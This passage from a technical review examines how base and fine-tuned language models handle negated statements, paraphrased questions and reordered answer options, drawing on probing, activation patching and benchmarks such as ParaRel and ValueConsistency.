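The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models scored at or near the maximum on the plain city statements, so a lack of geographical knowledge doesn't explain their failures either. The Gemma results are harder to interpret because the answer shares were only 18% for the 4B base model and 25% for the 12B one.

Since d′ depends only on how a model's log-odds rank the statements, a constant pull towards one answer word doesn't affect it. For example, adding 3 to every statement's log-odds would leave the ranking unchanged. A pull towards "False" therefore cannot by itself account for Apertus's score. OLMo 2 and Apertus both answered "False" to nearly every negated statement, and half the statements were false, so both models would have had an accuracy of about 50%. Accuracy would have hidden the difference between a weak ranking and a reversed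 one. A model with a perfect d′ ranked the statements correctly, but some of its verdicts may still have been wrong.

The position of the question also mattered. When Laubrock put the question after the statement instead of before it, OLMo 2 fell from 71% to 46% and Apertus from 27% to 7%. The fine-tuned versions hardly changed.

This pattern can mislead a researcher who uses the negation sum. Imagine a model that judges plain statements correctly but answers "False" whenever a statement contains "not". If the original statement is true, the model coherently answers "True" to it and "False" to its negation, but if the original is false, it answers "False" to both. The model would get a perfect score on a test made only from true statements and their negations, so a fair test needs false originals too.

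### What a probe can show

Laubrock next asked whether the models contained the information that their answers failed to use. A probe is a way to check this:

1. Run the model on each prompt and record its internal state at the last position, where the answer forms. Laubrock used a layer two thirds of the way through the network.
2. Fit a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that predicts from this state whether the statement is true.
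3. Test the classifier on statements that it did not see during fitting.

On the negated statements, the probes reached the maximum d′ in all six base models. In Apertus, a simple classifier could therefore separate true from false perfectly using the same state from which the model produced its backwards answers. After post-training, the probes were still at or near the maximum, while the poor answers had improved greatly. Laubrock describes this as a difference between the readout and the representation (the information inside the model).

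The perfect probe score is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Every statement in this set contains "not", so a statement is true exactly when the city isn't in the country named. A probe trained on the researcher's labels could therefore learn to classify any mismatch between city and country as true, and it would score perfectly even if the model had never combined the mismatch with the "not".

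Another of Laubrock's results suggests that something like this happened. He fitted a probe on the plain city statements and applied it unchanged to the negated ones. If the model had a general representation of truth, this probe should still have worked. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, it instead ranked false negated statements above true ones, with d′ of −1.28 and −1.43. The apparent truth signal reflected whether the city and country matched, regardless of the "not". After supervised fine-tuning, the same kind of probe ranked the true negated statements higher, weakly in OLMo 2 (d′ of 0.69) and strongly in Apertus (3.05).

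Laubrock concludes from the probes' perfect results that the combination of fact and negation was available in every model. For OLMo 2 and Apertus, it is safer to conclude only that the fact was available. Fitting one probe on a mixture of plain and negated statements would be a better test, because the probe could no longer succeed just by detecting a mismatch.

As Laubrock acknowledges, any probe shows only that information can be extracted from the model's internal states, and the model may not use that information.

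### Tracing the repair through the network

To find what the model does use, researchers can change its internals and see how its answers change. Laubrock did this in two ways, both using the fact that a fine-tuned model has the same architecture as its base model and was trained starting from that model's weights.

Model stitching builds a hybrid by joining the lower layers of either the base model or the fine-tuned model to the upper layers of the other, passing the internal state between them unchanged. If a hybrid answers as well as the fine-tuned model, the essential change from fine-tuning cannot have been in the layers taken from the base model.

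On the 300 pairs used here, the fine-tuned OLMo 2 ordered 99% of comparisons correctly and the base model 67%. Replacing the first 8 of the fine-tuned model's 32 layers with base layers left its score above 99%, but replacing the first 16 lowered it to 61%. In Apertus, replacing 8 layers did not lower the score, replacing 12 lowered it to 83%, and replacing 16 brought back the reversed order, with a score of 25%. The improvement from fine-tuning therefore depended mainly on layers 9 to 16. In the reverse swap, the first 12 fine-tuned layers of Apertus were enough to correct the answers even with base layers above them. The base model's upper layers could evidently produce the right answers when the lower layers supplied the right input.

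Stitched hybrids sometimes score outside the range of the two models they came from, which is a weakness of the method. For example, the OLMo 2 hybrid with 8 base layers did slightly better than the fine-tuned model. Stitching results locate the weights that carry the change, but not necessarily the computation.

Activation patching is more selective, because it exchanges internal states only at chosen words of the prompt:

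1. Run one version of the model, the donor, on a prompt and store its internal state at every position after a certain layer.
2. Run the other version, the recipient, on the same prompt up to that layer.
3. Replace the recipient's states at some positions with the donor's, for example only at the words of the statement.
4. Let the recipient finish, and measure how far its answers have moved towards the donor's.

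In this prompt, only the request for a one-word answer and "Answer:" follow the statement. Copying the fine-tuned model's layer-16 states at those positions into the base model fully repaired its answers in OLMo 2 (from 67% to 99%) and Apertus (from 27% to over 99%). Copying the base model's states into the fine-tuned model at the same positions undid most or all of the improvement from fine-tuning.

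Patching at more layers showed that the repair began at different words in the two models. In OLMo 2, patching in the fine-tuned states at the statement's own words closed 82% of the d′ gap between the base and fine-tuned versions at layer 12. By layer 16, patching those words closed only 33% of the gap, while the figure for the words after the statement had risen to 97%. In Apertus, patching the statement's words never closed more than 23% of the gap, and patching the words after it already closed 96% at layer 10.

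Fine-tuning had thus changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated sentence, even when the statement came before the question and the model processed it before the task appeared. In Apertus, fine-tuning mostly changed how the model uses the statement when it is about to answer. "Faulty readout" describes Apertus well but OLMo 2 less well, because the base OLMo 2 model seems not to have combined the "not" with the fact in a form that its upper layers could use.

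The two Gemma models fall in between. The statement's words carried up to 19% of the gap in the 4B model and up to 45% in the 12B model. From about the middle of the network, the words after the statement carried nearly all of it. Earlier in the 12B model, a third of the way through the network, the opening instruction and question carried 90%. Laubrock included the Gemma models despite their low answer shares, so their results are weaker evidence than those from OLMo 2 and Apertus.

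Patching also may not show where a difference between two models began. By the middle of the network, the positions after the statement already contain information from it. A successful patch there shows where the difference is at that layer, but it may have arisen in an earlier layer.

### Negation in longer sentences

So and colleagues tested whether models can recognise the negation of sentences much longer than "The city of Bokaro is not in China". For each of 1,261 sentences, mostly from Wikipedia, the model chooses among four options. The correct option negates the main clause. The others negate only a minor part of the sentence, contradict it without using "not", or paraphrase it. For example, if the original describes chromosome 2 as the second-largest human chromosome and gives its length, the correct option denies that it is the second-largest, and the most tempting wrong option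 denies only the length.

The benchmark covers base models and their tuned versions. With lettered options, a short definition of the task and no solved examples, the base version of Qwen3 8B scored 69%, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each scored 47%, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 26%. Guessing would give 25%. Eleven people averaged 78% on a sample of 50 items, with individual scores from 58% to 96%, so the task is not easy for people either.

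Qwen3 8B, the base model that ordered Laubrock's negated statements perfectly, missed nearly a third of the items here. Applying "not" to a single fact is evidently easier than working out how much of a long sentence it covers. The wrong answers also suggest this. When the researchers scored the full text of each option, about three quarters of Gemma 2 9B's errors were sentences with "not" in the wrong place, so the model was responding to the word but not reliably to its position.

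The format also made a large difference here. Qwen3 8B scored 69% with letters but only 47% with the full text of the options. The much smaller Gemma 2 2B did better with full text, scoring 44% compared with 24% with letters, which fits the earlier finding that small base models struggle to match letters to options. A researcher who used only one format would have seriously underestimated one of the two models.

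Putting ten solved examples in the prompt also raised the score of the base version of Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, from 57% to 78% with lettered options. Since examples in the prompt don't change a model's weights, part of its initial failure came from not applying an ability it already had. The examples may also have clarified the task, because the benchmark defines negation more strictly than everyday usage does.

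### "Should" and "should not"

The closest large test of negation in moral questions used assistants rather than base models. In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked them to agree or disagree with proposals such as "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun class 12 of the models as commercial, and the other four were small open-weight models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. All 16 models returned the required structured reply, a decision followed by reasons, on every dilemma, so the small models were almost certainly post-trained as well.

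The audit's main measure is the Negation Sensitivity Index, the gap between the highest and lowest rates of support for an action across different wordings. Disagreeing with "should not" counts as support. With only a "should" and a "should not" version, the index equals the size of b, the pull in a flip pair. But the published ranking uses four wordings, two of which add a goal and a condition, so it doesn't measure negation alone.

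For the simple pair, the results were as follows. The last two columns apply the flip-pair formulas to the group averages.

| Group | Support with "should" | Support with "should not" | Stance z | Pull b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.01 | −0.53 |
| US commercial models | 0.25 | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.09 |
| Chinese commercial models | 0.37 | 0.21 | −0.42 | 0.16 |

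The small models' 77% support under "should not" reflects their disagreement with most proposals of either kind, rather than enthusiasm for forbidden actions. Their average stance was almost exactly zero. Both commercial groups leaned against the actions overall, and the wording affected them much less.

Elkins and Chun attribute the small models' result to blindness to negation, because these models agreed with "should" and "should not" at about the same low rate. The individual dilemmas fit this explanation less well. The small models agreed 52% of the time that a desperate father should rob a store, but never agreed that he should not, so the "not" clearly had an effect, though in the wrong direction. A tendency to answer negative sentences with a negative word would explain this better. The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models behaved similarly, answering "False" to almost every negated statement.

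In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that may shelter both terrorists and civilians. The small models' support for firing was 100% in both the original and negated versions. Under Elkins and Chun's scoring, this means the models agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that he should not, which is consistent. Elkins and Chun nevertheless describe the negation as ignored here too.

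A forced decision can also conflict with the rest of the reply. Two people coded 198 of the replies by hand. Of the 102 that the automatic scoring had counted as support, 39 did not support the action. Among the small models, the decision conflicted with the reasons in 32% of the coded replies, compared with 3–5% in the commercial groups. Only one reply judged the action permissible but not required, which would have made two "disagree" answers coherent. The reasons came after the decision, so they may be rationalisations, but the small models' decisions were still an unreliable guide to the text that followed.

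### Missing knowledge or a faulty readout?

A base model that gets a negated question wrong may simply lack the fact, so the first thing to check is whether it also gets the plain version wrong. Missing knowledge seems to explain the errors on Laubrock's set of diverse facts. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79 and the probe reached only 2.15, so there was little more information for a better readout to recover. Post-training raised the d′ of the answers only to 1.84. A low probe score is not conclusive, because a simple classifier can miss information stored in a more complicated form, but here the probe and the answers agree.

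If a model handles the plain statement well and fails only on its negation, it probably doesn't lack the relevant knowledge. It may instead fail to combine the fact with "not", as seems largely the case in OLMo 2, or fail to turn the result into an answer, as in Apertus. A probe trained only on negated sentences can't distinguish these two failures. Patching can, but it requires a second version of the model that answers correctly.

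Laubrock also showed directly that training can change a readout while leaving the underlying information almost unchanged. He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and about 2,000 news texts, each labelled as written by a person or by an AI. The model learned to separate new human and AI news texts almost perfectly when the labels were correct, but stayed near chance when they were random. Probes fitted to the base model's states for the texts worked almost as well after the training.

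The correctly trained model then did worse than chance on short chat messages, ordering about 34% of comparisons correctly, even though a probe on its internal states was right on about 82%. The model was applying the signs of AI-written news to messages in which those signs indicated the opposite. A readout can therefore be systematically wrong, even when the answer is confident.

Moral questions are harder to diagnose because there are no agreed labels for fitting a probe. One proposed alternative is to search the activations for a signal that stays consistent under negation. A simpler check is to ask factual questions about the same story in the same format. Suppose a model answers "yes" both when asked whether the action in the peanut cookie story was wrong and when asked whether it was not wrong. The prompt states that the narrator used peanuts, so the model can also be asked whether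 the narrator used peanuts and whether the narrator did not. If it answers "yes" to both of these too, it probably has trouble with "not" or the answer words. If it answers both correctly, the conflict more likely has something to do with the moral question.

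## How much does rewording change the answer?

Rewording is an easier test than negation because a consistent model should give the same answer to both wordings. Base models have often failed it, although passing proves little, since a model that answers "yes" to everything would also pass.

### Facts in several wordings

The BERT scores used earlier to illustrate pairwise agreement come from ParaRel, which Elazar and colleagues built in 2021. It has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or which company developed a product. For each kind, they started with a pattern from LAMA, the older fill-in-the-blank collection. They then kept the correct paraphrases from an automatically generated set, searched Wikipedia for more and added some of their own. Two other experts corrected the patterns and threw out any they couldn't agree on. Graduate students checked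 a sample of 156 pairs and accepted 95.5% as paraphrases.

Elazar and colleagues measured consistency on the 31 kinds of fact that have only one right answer. Seven models each gave the same answer to both wordings in 50% to 61% of pairs. BERT-large correctly completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" with Amsterdam, but gave Madagascar when the wording was "native to" and Luxembourg when it was "-born person". Even when two wordings differed only in tense or word order, its answer changed in about 21% of pairs.

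Some of this inconsistency comes from gaps in what the model has learned. When a model hasn't learned a fact, its answer can depend on the wording. BERT-large gave matching answers for 65% of pairs when at least one wording had produced the right answer, and for 48% when none had. It was also far more consistent about capitals (92%) than about who owns what (44%). But these gaps can't be the whole explanation, since about a third of the pairs still disagreed when the model had got the fact right at least once.

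The same experiments show that a model can become more consistent while becoming less accurate. Elazar and colleagues trained BERT-base to give similar probabilities to paraphrases of three kinds of fact, then tested it on 25 others. Training for similarity alone raised consistency from 58% to 81% but lowered accuracy from 46% to 17%. When they also continued ordinary fill-in-the-blank training, consistency rose only to 64%, but accuracy stayed about the same, at 47%.

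Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, found much the same in a model without any such training. They translated ParaRel into 45 more languages and tested a multilingual version of BERT. It was as consistent in Japanese as in English (55% and 54% of pairs), but its accuracy was 13% in Japanese and 37% in English. This was partly because it kept repeating the same common, wrong word. They also found that removing the full stop at the end of each prompt, which doesn't change the meaning, lowered the original BERT's consistency in English from 57% to 53% and raised the multilingual model's in Chinese from 46% to 51%.

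### Questions about values

Research on political opinions at first suggested that rewording has less effect. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) tested pretrained models with six extra prompts and six paraphrasing tools and found their political leanings "moderately stable". A year later, Moore and colleagues, whose divergence measure was described earlier in this report, published the main study of value questions that includes base models.

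Their dataset, ValueConsistency, has more than 8,000 questions on over 300 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese, counting every paraphrase and translation. Without the translations, it has 3,793 wordings on 180 topics. Each question has five wordings, so there are about 760 different questions. The topics range from euthanasia and gun control to Thanksgiving and sushi.

Moore and colleagues used GPT-4 to write nearly all of their dataset. The paraphrase prompt asked for rewordings that kept the same answer options and didn't lean in any direction. The researchers then read all the English paraphrases and removed those that changed the meaning, which were three of 657 on controversial topics and none of 396 on uncontroversial ones. For the other languages, they asked annotators whether all the wordings of a question asked the same thing. The annotators agreed for 389 of 562 sets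 (69%). That is significantly better than guessing but leaves nearly a third of the sets in doubt, so the English results are more reliable.

The main pairs of base and tuned models were Llama 2 and Llama 3, both with 70 billion parameters, and Yi, with 34 billion. Moore and colleagues presented lettered options in random order and measured the probability of each letter. They also gave base models one solved example, "Is this a question?", with the answer "yes". For comparison, 81 people in the United States answered all the paraphrases of one question per topic, and another 84 answered several related questions about one topic.

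The related questions test something looser than paraphrase consistency. Whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether it should be legal are different questions, but most people's answers to them go together. Moore and colleagues call disagreement between such answers topic inconsistency. For controversial US topics in English, on a scale with a maximum of about 0.46, the scores were:

| | Average topic inconsistency | Steadiest topic | Least steady topic |
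|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, base | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, tuned | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |

When questions were paraphrased, large models were at least as consistent as people, and base models were generally more consistent than their tuned versions. Llama 3 was the exception, but Moore and colleagues describe it in two conflicting ways. In the main text, they report that the tuned Llama 3 is about 33% "less" consistent than its base version, while in a figure caption they name Llama 3 as the one case where the base model isn't more consistent. The sentence in the main text contrasts Llama 3 with all the other tuned models, which were less consistent than their base versions. So "less consistent" is probably a slip for "less inconsistent", and tuning probably made Llama 3 more consistent under strict rewording.

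The comparison with people also favors the models. A person could answer only yes or no, so any change of mind counted as a complete reversal, whereas the probability a model gave an answer could shift from 0.60 to 0.40 with almost no effect on its measured consistency. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that this probably overstates human inconsistency. When they counted only the models' top answers, the gap between people and models shrank.

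### Steady or merely undecided?

The claim that base models are "more consistent" has the same weakness, since a model could earn a low divergence by never committing itself.

An average of 0.12 could come from a model that often switches sides or from one that never does. A model that supports a topic with a probability of 0.67 on half of the related questions and 0.33 on the other half switches sides on half of them and scores about 0.12. A model that gives 0.95 on half of the questions and 0.70 on the rest never switches sides, but it also scores about 0.12. (Both calculations assume that the published scores are square roots, as their maximum suggests.) Even the 0.20 for Llama 3 base's least steady topic could come from a model that alternates between 0.77 and 0.23.

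The published data aren't enough to tell these two models apart. Moore and colleagues checked that the option letters received most of the probability, which rules out a low answer share, but that probability could still be split evenly between the letters. Telling the models apart would require a count of reversed top answers, or the average distance from 0.5, for base and tuned versions separately, and the divergence scores provide neither. The idea that flat answers explain the base models' advantage is therefore an inference.

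The inference is still fairly good, partly because the base model's score depended so little on the topic. The tuned Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia, while the base version scored about 0.1 and 0.2. The women's rights questions include whether women should get equal pay for equal work, which a model with firm views should easily have answered consistently.

The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, a closely related model, also gave "yes" a probability that varied little. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025) gave the model 60 answers to a political questionnaire from a member of the Swiss parliament and had it predict that member's answer to one more question. They repeated this for seven target questions and up to 192 members. The base model's probability of "yes" averaged 55%, with a standard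 deviation of only 9 percentage points. For the tuned version, the average was 50% and the standard deviation was 41 points.

A set of answers with a spread of 9 points would score about 0.06 at most on Moore and colleagues' divergence scale. Yet these answers covered politicians of different parties and subjects as different as state security and stay-at-home parenting, and the model's top answer was "no" in 362 of 1,222 cases. Anyone who looked only at the divergence would have concluded that the model held one very stable position.

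The base model's answers were flatter than the evidence in the questionnaire justified, since the tuned version predicted 84% of the answers correctly and the base version 55%. The result doesn't transfer directly to ValueConsistency, which uses a slightly older Llama, letters instead of answer words and one solved example instead of 60. The smaller 8B base model's answers were less flat, with a standard deviation of 23 points.

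Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, found a more extreme case in older base models. They asked Pythia and GPT-J to sort sentences from medical abstracts into four kinds of causal claim. The entropy of the models' answers was 1.32 to 1.35, close to the 1.39 that equal probability for all four would give. Pythia 7B got 24.9% of the original sentences right and 25.2% of their paraphrases, so its accuracy barely changed with rewording but was about what random guessing would achieve. The Pythia models' probabilities did change with the wording, becoming slightly more even on the paraphrases.

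A tendency to answer "yes", which Moore and colleagues found in their models, could also explain a low score. It could make a model look consistent across paraphrases, but it would make the model look less consistent across related questions on the same topic. On controversial US topics in English, "yes" meant support for only 65% of the wordings, so a model that confidently answered "yes" throughout would often have seemed to change sides. The tendency therefore can't explain the base models' advantage on topics, where that advantage was clearest.

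In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) reworded and reordered the answer scales of 1,235 opinion questions. They found that base models failed basic standards of reliability and in some cases reversed position on the same question.

### Synonyms, antonyms and leading questions

A score averaged over all kinds of paraphrase can't show which changes of wording do the damage. Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, separated four kinds for yes/no questions. With an invented example, "Is Bokaro a large city?", they would look like this:

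- Synonym substitution: "Is Bokaro a big city?"
- Antonym substitution: "Is Bokaro a small city?"
- An agreement-seeking phrase: "Bokaro is a large city, isn't it?"
- A stronger agreement-seeking phrase: "Surely you agree that Bokaro is a large city?"

Antonyms caused particular trouble in the open and commercial models tested, and many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement. Replacing a word with its antonym is closer to negating the question than to paraphrasing it, because a consistent model usually has to change its answer. The trouble with antonyms therefore fits the difficulties with "not". However, a model can consistently answer "no" to both "large" and "small", since something can be neither.

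Most of this evidence is about models in general, but some concerns base models. *Analyzing How Question Expressions Change the Answer Tendencies of Large Language Models*, an earlier study by the same team (Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues, 2025), compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" before and after rewording. Antonyms and modality markers, which express the speaker's attitude to a claim, tended to reduce consistency. Pretrained models already showed this effect, and solved examples in the prompt reduced it. Some of the tendencies in the 2026 study were also present in pretrained models, and post-training did not fully remove them.

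Ending a question with "isn't it?" should make a base model more likely to answer "yes", because people mostly add the phrase to claims they believe, and the reply is often "yes". This increase reflects what the questioner seems to think, so a researcher who wants to measure the model's own leaning should leave such phrases out. The shift isn't always towards "yes". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* summarises a 2025 study in which models leaned towards "No" in English. The study used almost 38,000 question variations on legal texts, worded as "do you agree" or "don't you agree".

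*Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt* (Alhetelah and Ahmad, 2026) tested ordinary paraphrases of opinion questions, but only on assistants, not base models. GPT-4o mini wrote 200 questions with five paraphrases each, and one author checked every paraphrase and corrected about 7%. Five assistants answered "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For the three most consistent, DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 90% of answers matched the most common answer to the same question. The share was lower but still high for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

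A second measure separated the models much more sharply. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A model that says "yes" to 90% of all questions would agree with itself 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If its observed agreement is 90%, its kappa (κ), which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. For a model that says "yes" half the time, the same 90% agreement gives κ = 0.80. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek scored between 0.64 and 0.67, while Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 both scored about 0.31. The last two probably scored lower because they gave the same answer to most questions, which would also explain why they agreed with each other 93% of the time. Kappa could also help with base models, because a model can't raise its score by always saying "yes".

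Researchers can also reword the instruction and leave the proposition unchanged. When *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) asked an assistant version of Mistral 7B how it "perceives" a set of political propositions instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 on a scale where lower means further left. Most of the instability came from a subset of the propositions. Averages over many questions can vary less than single answers. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), smaller models sometimes switched their vote on a motion when the prompt changed, but each model's overall political position stayed much the same.

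### When a different answer is reasonable

All these scores assume that the wordings mean the same thing. ParaRel deliberately uses a loose definition that requires only "quasi-paraphrases". For instance, a person can be native to a place without having been born there. This rarely matters much with facts, because the wrong answers are often wrong in every sense of the word. Adriaan Pauw, for example, was not a native of Madagascar in any sense. Fierro and Søgaard checked how much bad paraphrases distort the scores. Native speakers judged 16% of the translated patterns they reviewed to be wrong and amended another 20%, but the corrections changed consistency by only one or two points in a couple of languages.

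Opinion questions are harder to paraphrase, because a small change in wording can change a careful person's answer. One of Alhetelah and Ahmad's original questions asks whether higher education should be free for students. One paraphrase asks whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden", and another asks whether the reader supports "publicly funded" college for all citizens. Someone could think free university is fair but unaffordable, or support public funding alongside modest fees. That person could reasonably answer "yes" to one wording and "no" to another, but the study would count the difference as instability.

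ValueConsistency also contains loose paraphrases, even after its checks. Moore and colleagues removed a paraphrase that asked about the government's "responsibility" instead of what it should do. But they kept a set that asks both whether businesses "should have the right" to refuse service to LGBTQ+ people on religious grounds and whether they "can", which could be a question about current law. That set was among the ones models answered most consistently, so a loose paraphrase doesn't always change the answer.

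The problem is worse for related questions. The euthanasia set asks whether euthanasia is morally acceptable and whether people could misuse it if it were legal. Many supporters would say "yes" to both, but the second "yes" presumably counts as opposition. Euthanasia was one of the least consistent topics for the tuned models and for people. Some of that apparent inconsistency may reflect an ability to tell the questions apart, and a base model with flat answers would score better because it lacks that ability.

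Other studies change the meaning on purpose. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) varies the political terminology and premises of its questions to measure how the answers shift. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) asks about the same political post in terms of agreement, support, favorability, alignment and compatibility. Someone can find a post compatible with their views without supporting it, so these five wordings should produce similar but not identical answers.

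Where one wording makes a weaker claim than another, a researcher can replace the demand for equal answers with a one-sided rule. If it is acceptable for governments to use censorship for national security, then such censorship can be justified. The converse doesn't hold, since it might be justified only in rare emergencies. Hence

P("yes" to "can be justified") ≥ P("yes" to "is acceptable")

Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.45 obey the rule and show no inconsistency, although the top answer changes. Probabilities of 0.45 and 0.70 break it.

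Where the difference in meaning is too vague for such a rule, human answers are the best available guide. Having one person answer both questions shows whether the difference matters in practice, while annotators asked whether the questions are "the same" tend to say yes without much thought. The 81 people who answered Moore and colleagues' paraphrases provide such a baseline, although some of their answers must have changed because of inattention rather than the wording.

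## How much do option order and the words "yes" and "no" change the answer?

Researchers can test consistency without rewording the question by changing only how the prompt presents the answers. This avoids the objection that a paraphrase changed the question's meaning. "A. Yes, B. No" and "A. No, B. Yes" offer the same choice, so a model with a stance on the question should choose the same answer in either order. Many base models don't, and some of the smaller ones mostly pick the same letter whichever answer it stands for.

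### Four reasons to choose "A"

Suppose a prompt asks whether the narrator of the peanut cookie story did something morally wrong, and lists "A. Yes" and "B. No". The model gives "A" a rescaled probability of 0.90. There are four possible reasons:

- The model leans towards the position that the act was wrong.
- It favours whatever comes first in the list.
- It favours the letter A, wherever the letter appears.
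- It favours the word "yes", whatever the question.

A base model may choose "A. Yes" because it leans towards the position, or because it favours the word "yes", the first option or the letter A. Only a leaning towards the position is a stance, and a single prompt can't isolate it because all four reasons raise the probability of the same token. Separating them takes several swaps. Printing "A. No" above "B. Yes" moves "yes" away from both first place and the letter A. Printing "B. No" above "A. Yes" moves "yes" to second place but keeps its letter. Negating the question makes "yes" support the opposite position. A prompt that ends "(Yes or No)" has no letters, but the other three reasons remain.

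The simplest remedy is to ask in both orders and average. Suppose the endorsement probability is 0.90 when the supporting answer comes first and 0.30 when it comes second. Then

- mean endorsement = (0.90 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.60
- order effect = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

The mean and the order effect are equal here only by coincidence. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.50, the mean would be 0.70 and the order effect 0.40. The two prompts are a flip pair, so the order effect is b, and the mean carries the same information as z. Averaging the log-odds of the original probabilities, instead of the probabilities themselves, gives 0.66.

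The mean is hard to interpret without the order effect. A model that scores 0.61 in one order and 0.59 in the other also averages 0.60, but it supports the same position both times, while the model with 0.90 and 0.30 supports opposite positions in the two orders.

### Census questions in every order

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied order averaging to 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. These included the base models GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, MPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3, and several tuned models. The 25 multiple-choice questions came from the US Census Bureau's 2019 American Community Survey and covered subjects such as sex, education, health insurance, military service and income.

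The researchers asked each question with its answers in every possible order, keeping the letters in alphabetical order. They limited this to 5,000 orders for questions with more than six answers, and to 50 for OpenAI's models because of the cost. They then averaged the results to get the probability of each answer, such as "female", regardless of its letter, and the probability of each letter, such as "A", regardless of its answer.

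The average by letter shows whether the model favours "A". With k options, each answer stands beside "A" in 1/k of the orders. A model that cares only about the answers will therefore give "A" an average probability of 1/k, however strong its preferences are. The A-bias is the departure from this:

A-bias = P("A") − 1/k

In the example above, the model gives "A" a probability of 0.90 in one order. In the other order, it gives the supporting answer, now "B", 0.30, so "A" gets 0.70. The average for "A" is 0.80, so the A-bias is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30, which is half the order effect. With two options, a model that always chose "A" would have an A-bias of 0.50.

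Every model had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which came close to choosing one letter every time, and it was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. Since the letters stayed in alphabetical order, this measure combines a preference for the letter A with a preference for first place. When the researchers moved the letter A around the list, the models still had a substantial preference for it, so the letter itself affects the answer. Because of this bias, GPT-2 would seem to represent a mostly female or a mostly male population depending on the order of the two answers about sex.

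To see whether the content of the questions mattered at all, the researchers measured how evenly each model spread its probability. Their measure was normalised entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c) / log k

Normalized entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all k answers are equally likely. For Americans' answers, it varies greatly between questions. They split almost evenly when asked their sex, but nearly all answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months. The entropy of base models' answers rose steadily with model size and hardly depended on the question.

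That trend disappeared once the researchers averaged over option orders. Base models of every size had a normalised entropy of about 1 on every question, so their averaged answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

A model's average over option orders can be uniform for two reasons. With two options, a model that always chooses "A" gives each answer a probability of 1 in one order and 0 in the other, which averages to 0.50. A model that gives both answers 0.50 in every order has the same average. The small models' strong bias towards "A" and the large models' higher initial entropy suggest that the small models were mostly of the first kind and the large models closer to the second. If so, the apparent effect of size was a change from following the letter to having hardly any preference.

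However, entropy is only slightly below its maximum when two probabilities are close to even. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 give a normalised entropy of 0.97, and even 0.70 and 0.30 give 0.88. An entropy of "about 1" is therefore compatible with a weak leaning, such as the 0.60 in the example.

The near-uniform answers also undermine the common practice of using opinion surveys to find which group of people a model most resembles. A model that answers almost uniformly will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that base models best matched people who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic. When people in those surveys were grouped by income, politics or religion, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same relationship across about 1,500 questions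 from US opinion surveys and 2,300 from international ones.

### Does this apply to moral and factual questions?

Census questions are about the person filling in the form, but the prompts didn't describe that person. An even split between answers is reasonable for a question about the person's sex, but not for whether they gave birth in the past year, because "no" is far more likely for a random American. The census results therefore combine questions that a model had no basis for answering with questions on which it failed to use what it probably knew.

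The truth of a factual statement like "The city of Bokaro is in India" doesn't depend on who is answering. Laubrock's near-perfect results for the base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 were also averages over both orders of "True" and "False", so averaging evidently doesn't erase a judgment that a model can express.

Moral questions fall somewhere in between. The peanut cookie story gives readers everything they need to judge the narrator, but people's verdicts on harder cases differ, and a base model may have learned to continue the text with any of them. The closest evidence comes from the opinion surveys, where the similarity scores track how evenly each group is divided. This doesn't establish that every model is undecided on every opinion question. The lettered format may also have made the base models seem to have fewer opinions than they did, since small models are bad at matching letters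 to answers.

The warning about using a single order still applies. If a base model gives a moral position a probability of 0.90 in one order, it may have a strong stance or a strong preference for "A", and only testing the other order can show which.

### Newer base models with the options reversed

More recent base models look much steadier in a reversal test from *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The paper aims to predict which base models will become good assistants. Each test item shows a request and two responses, A and B, only one of which meets every requirement. The prompt includes two solved examples, one answered "A" and one answered "B". The team tested 16 base models, from 4 billion to about a trillion parameters, then swapped the two responses in every item about following complex instructions and tested the models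 again.

Average accuracy was 64.1% in the original order and 63.4% after the swap. Accuracy changed by less than two points for 14 of the 16 models, but it fell by about three points for Qwen3 4B and from 68.5% to 59.9% for Qwen3 14B. The team takes the small average change as confirmation that the models relied on the meaning of the responses, not their position.

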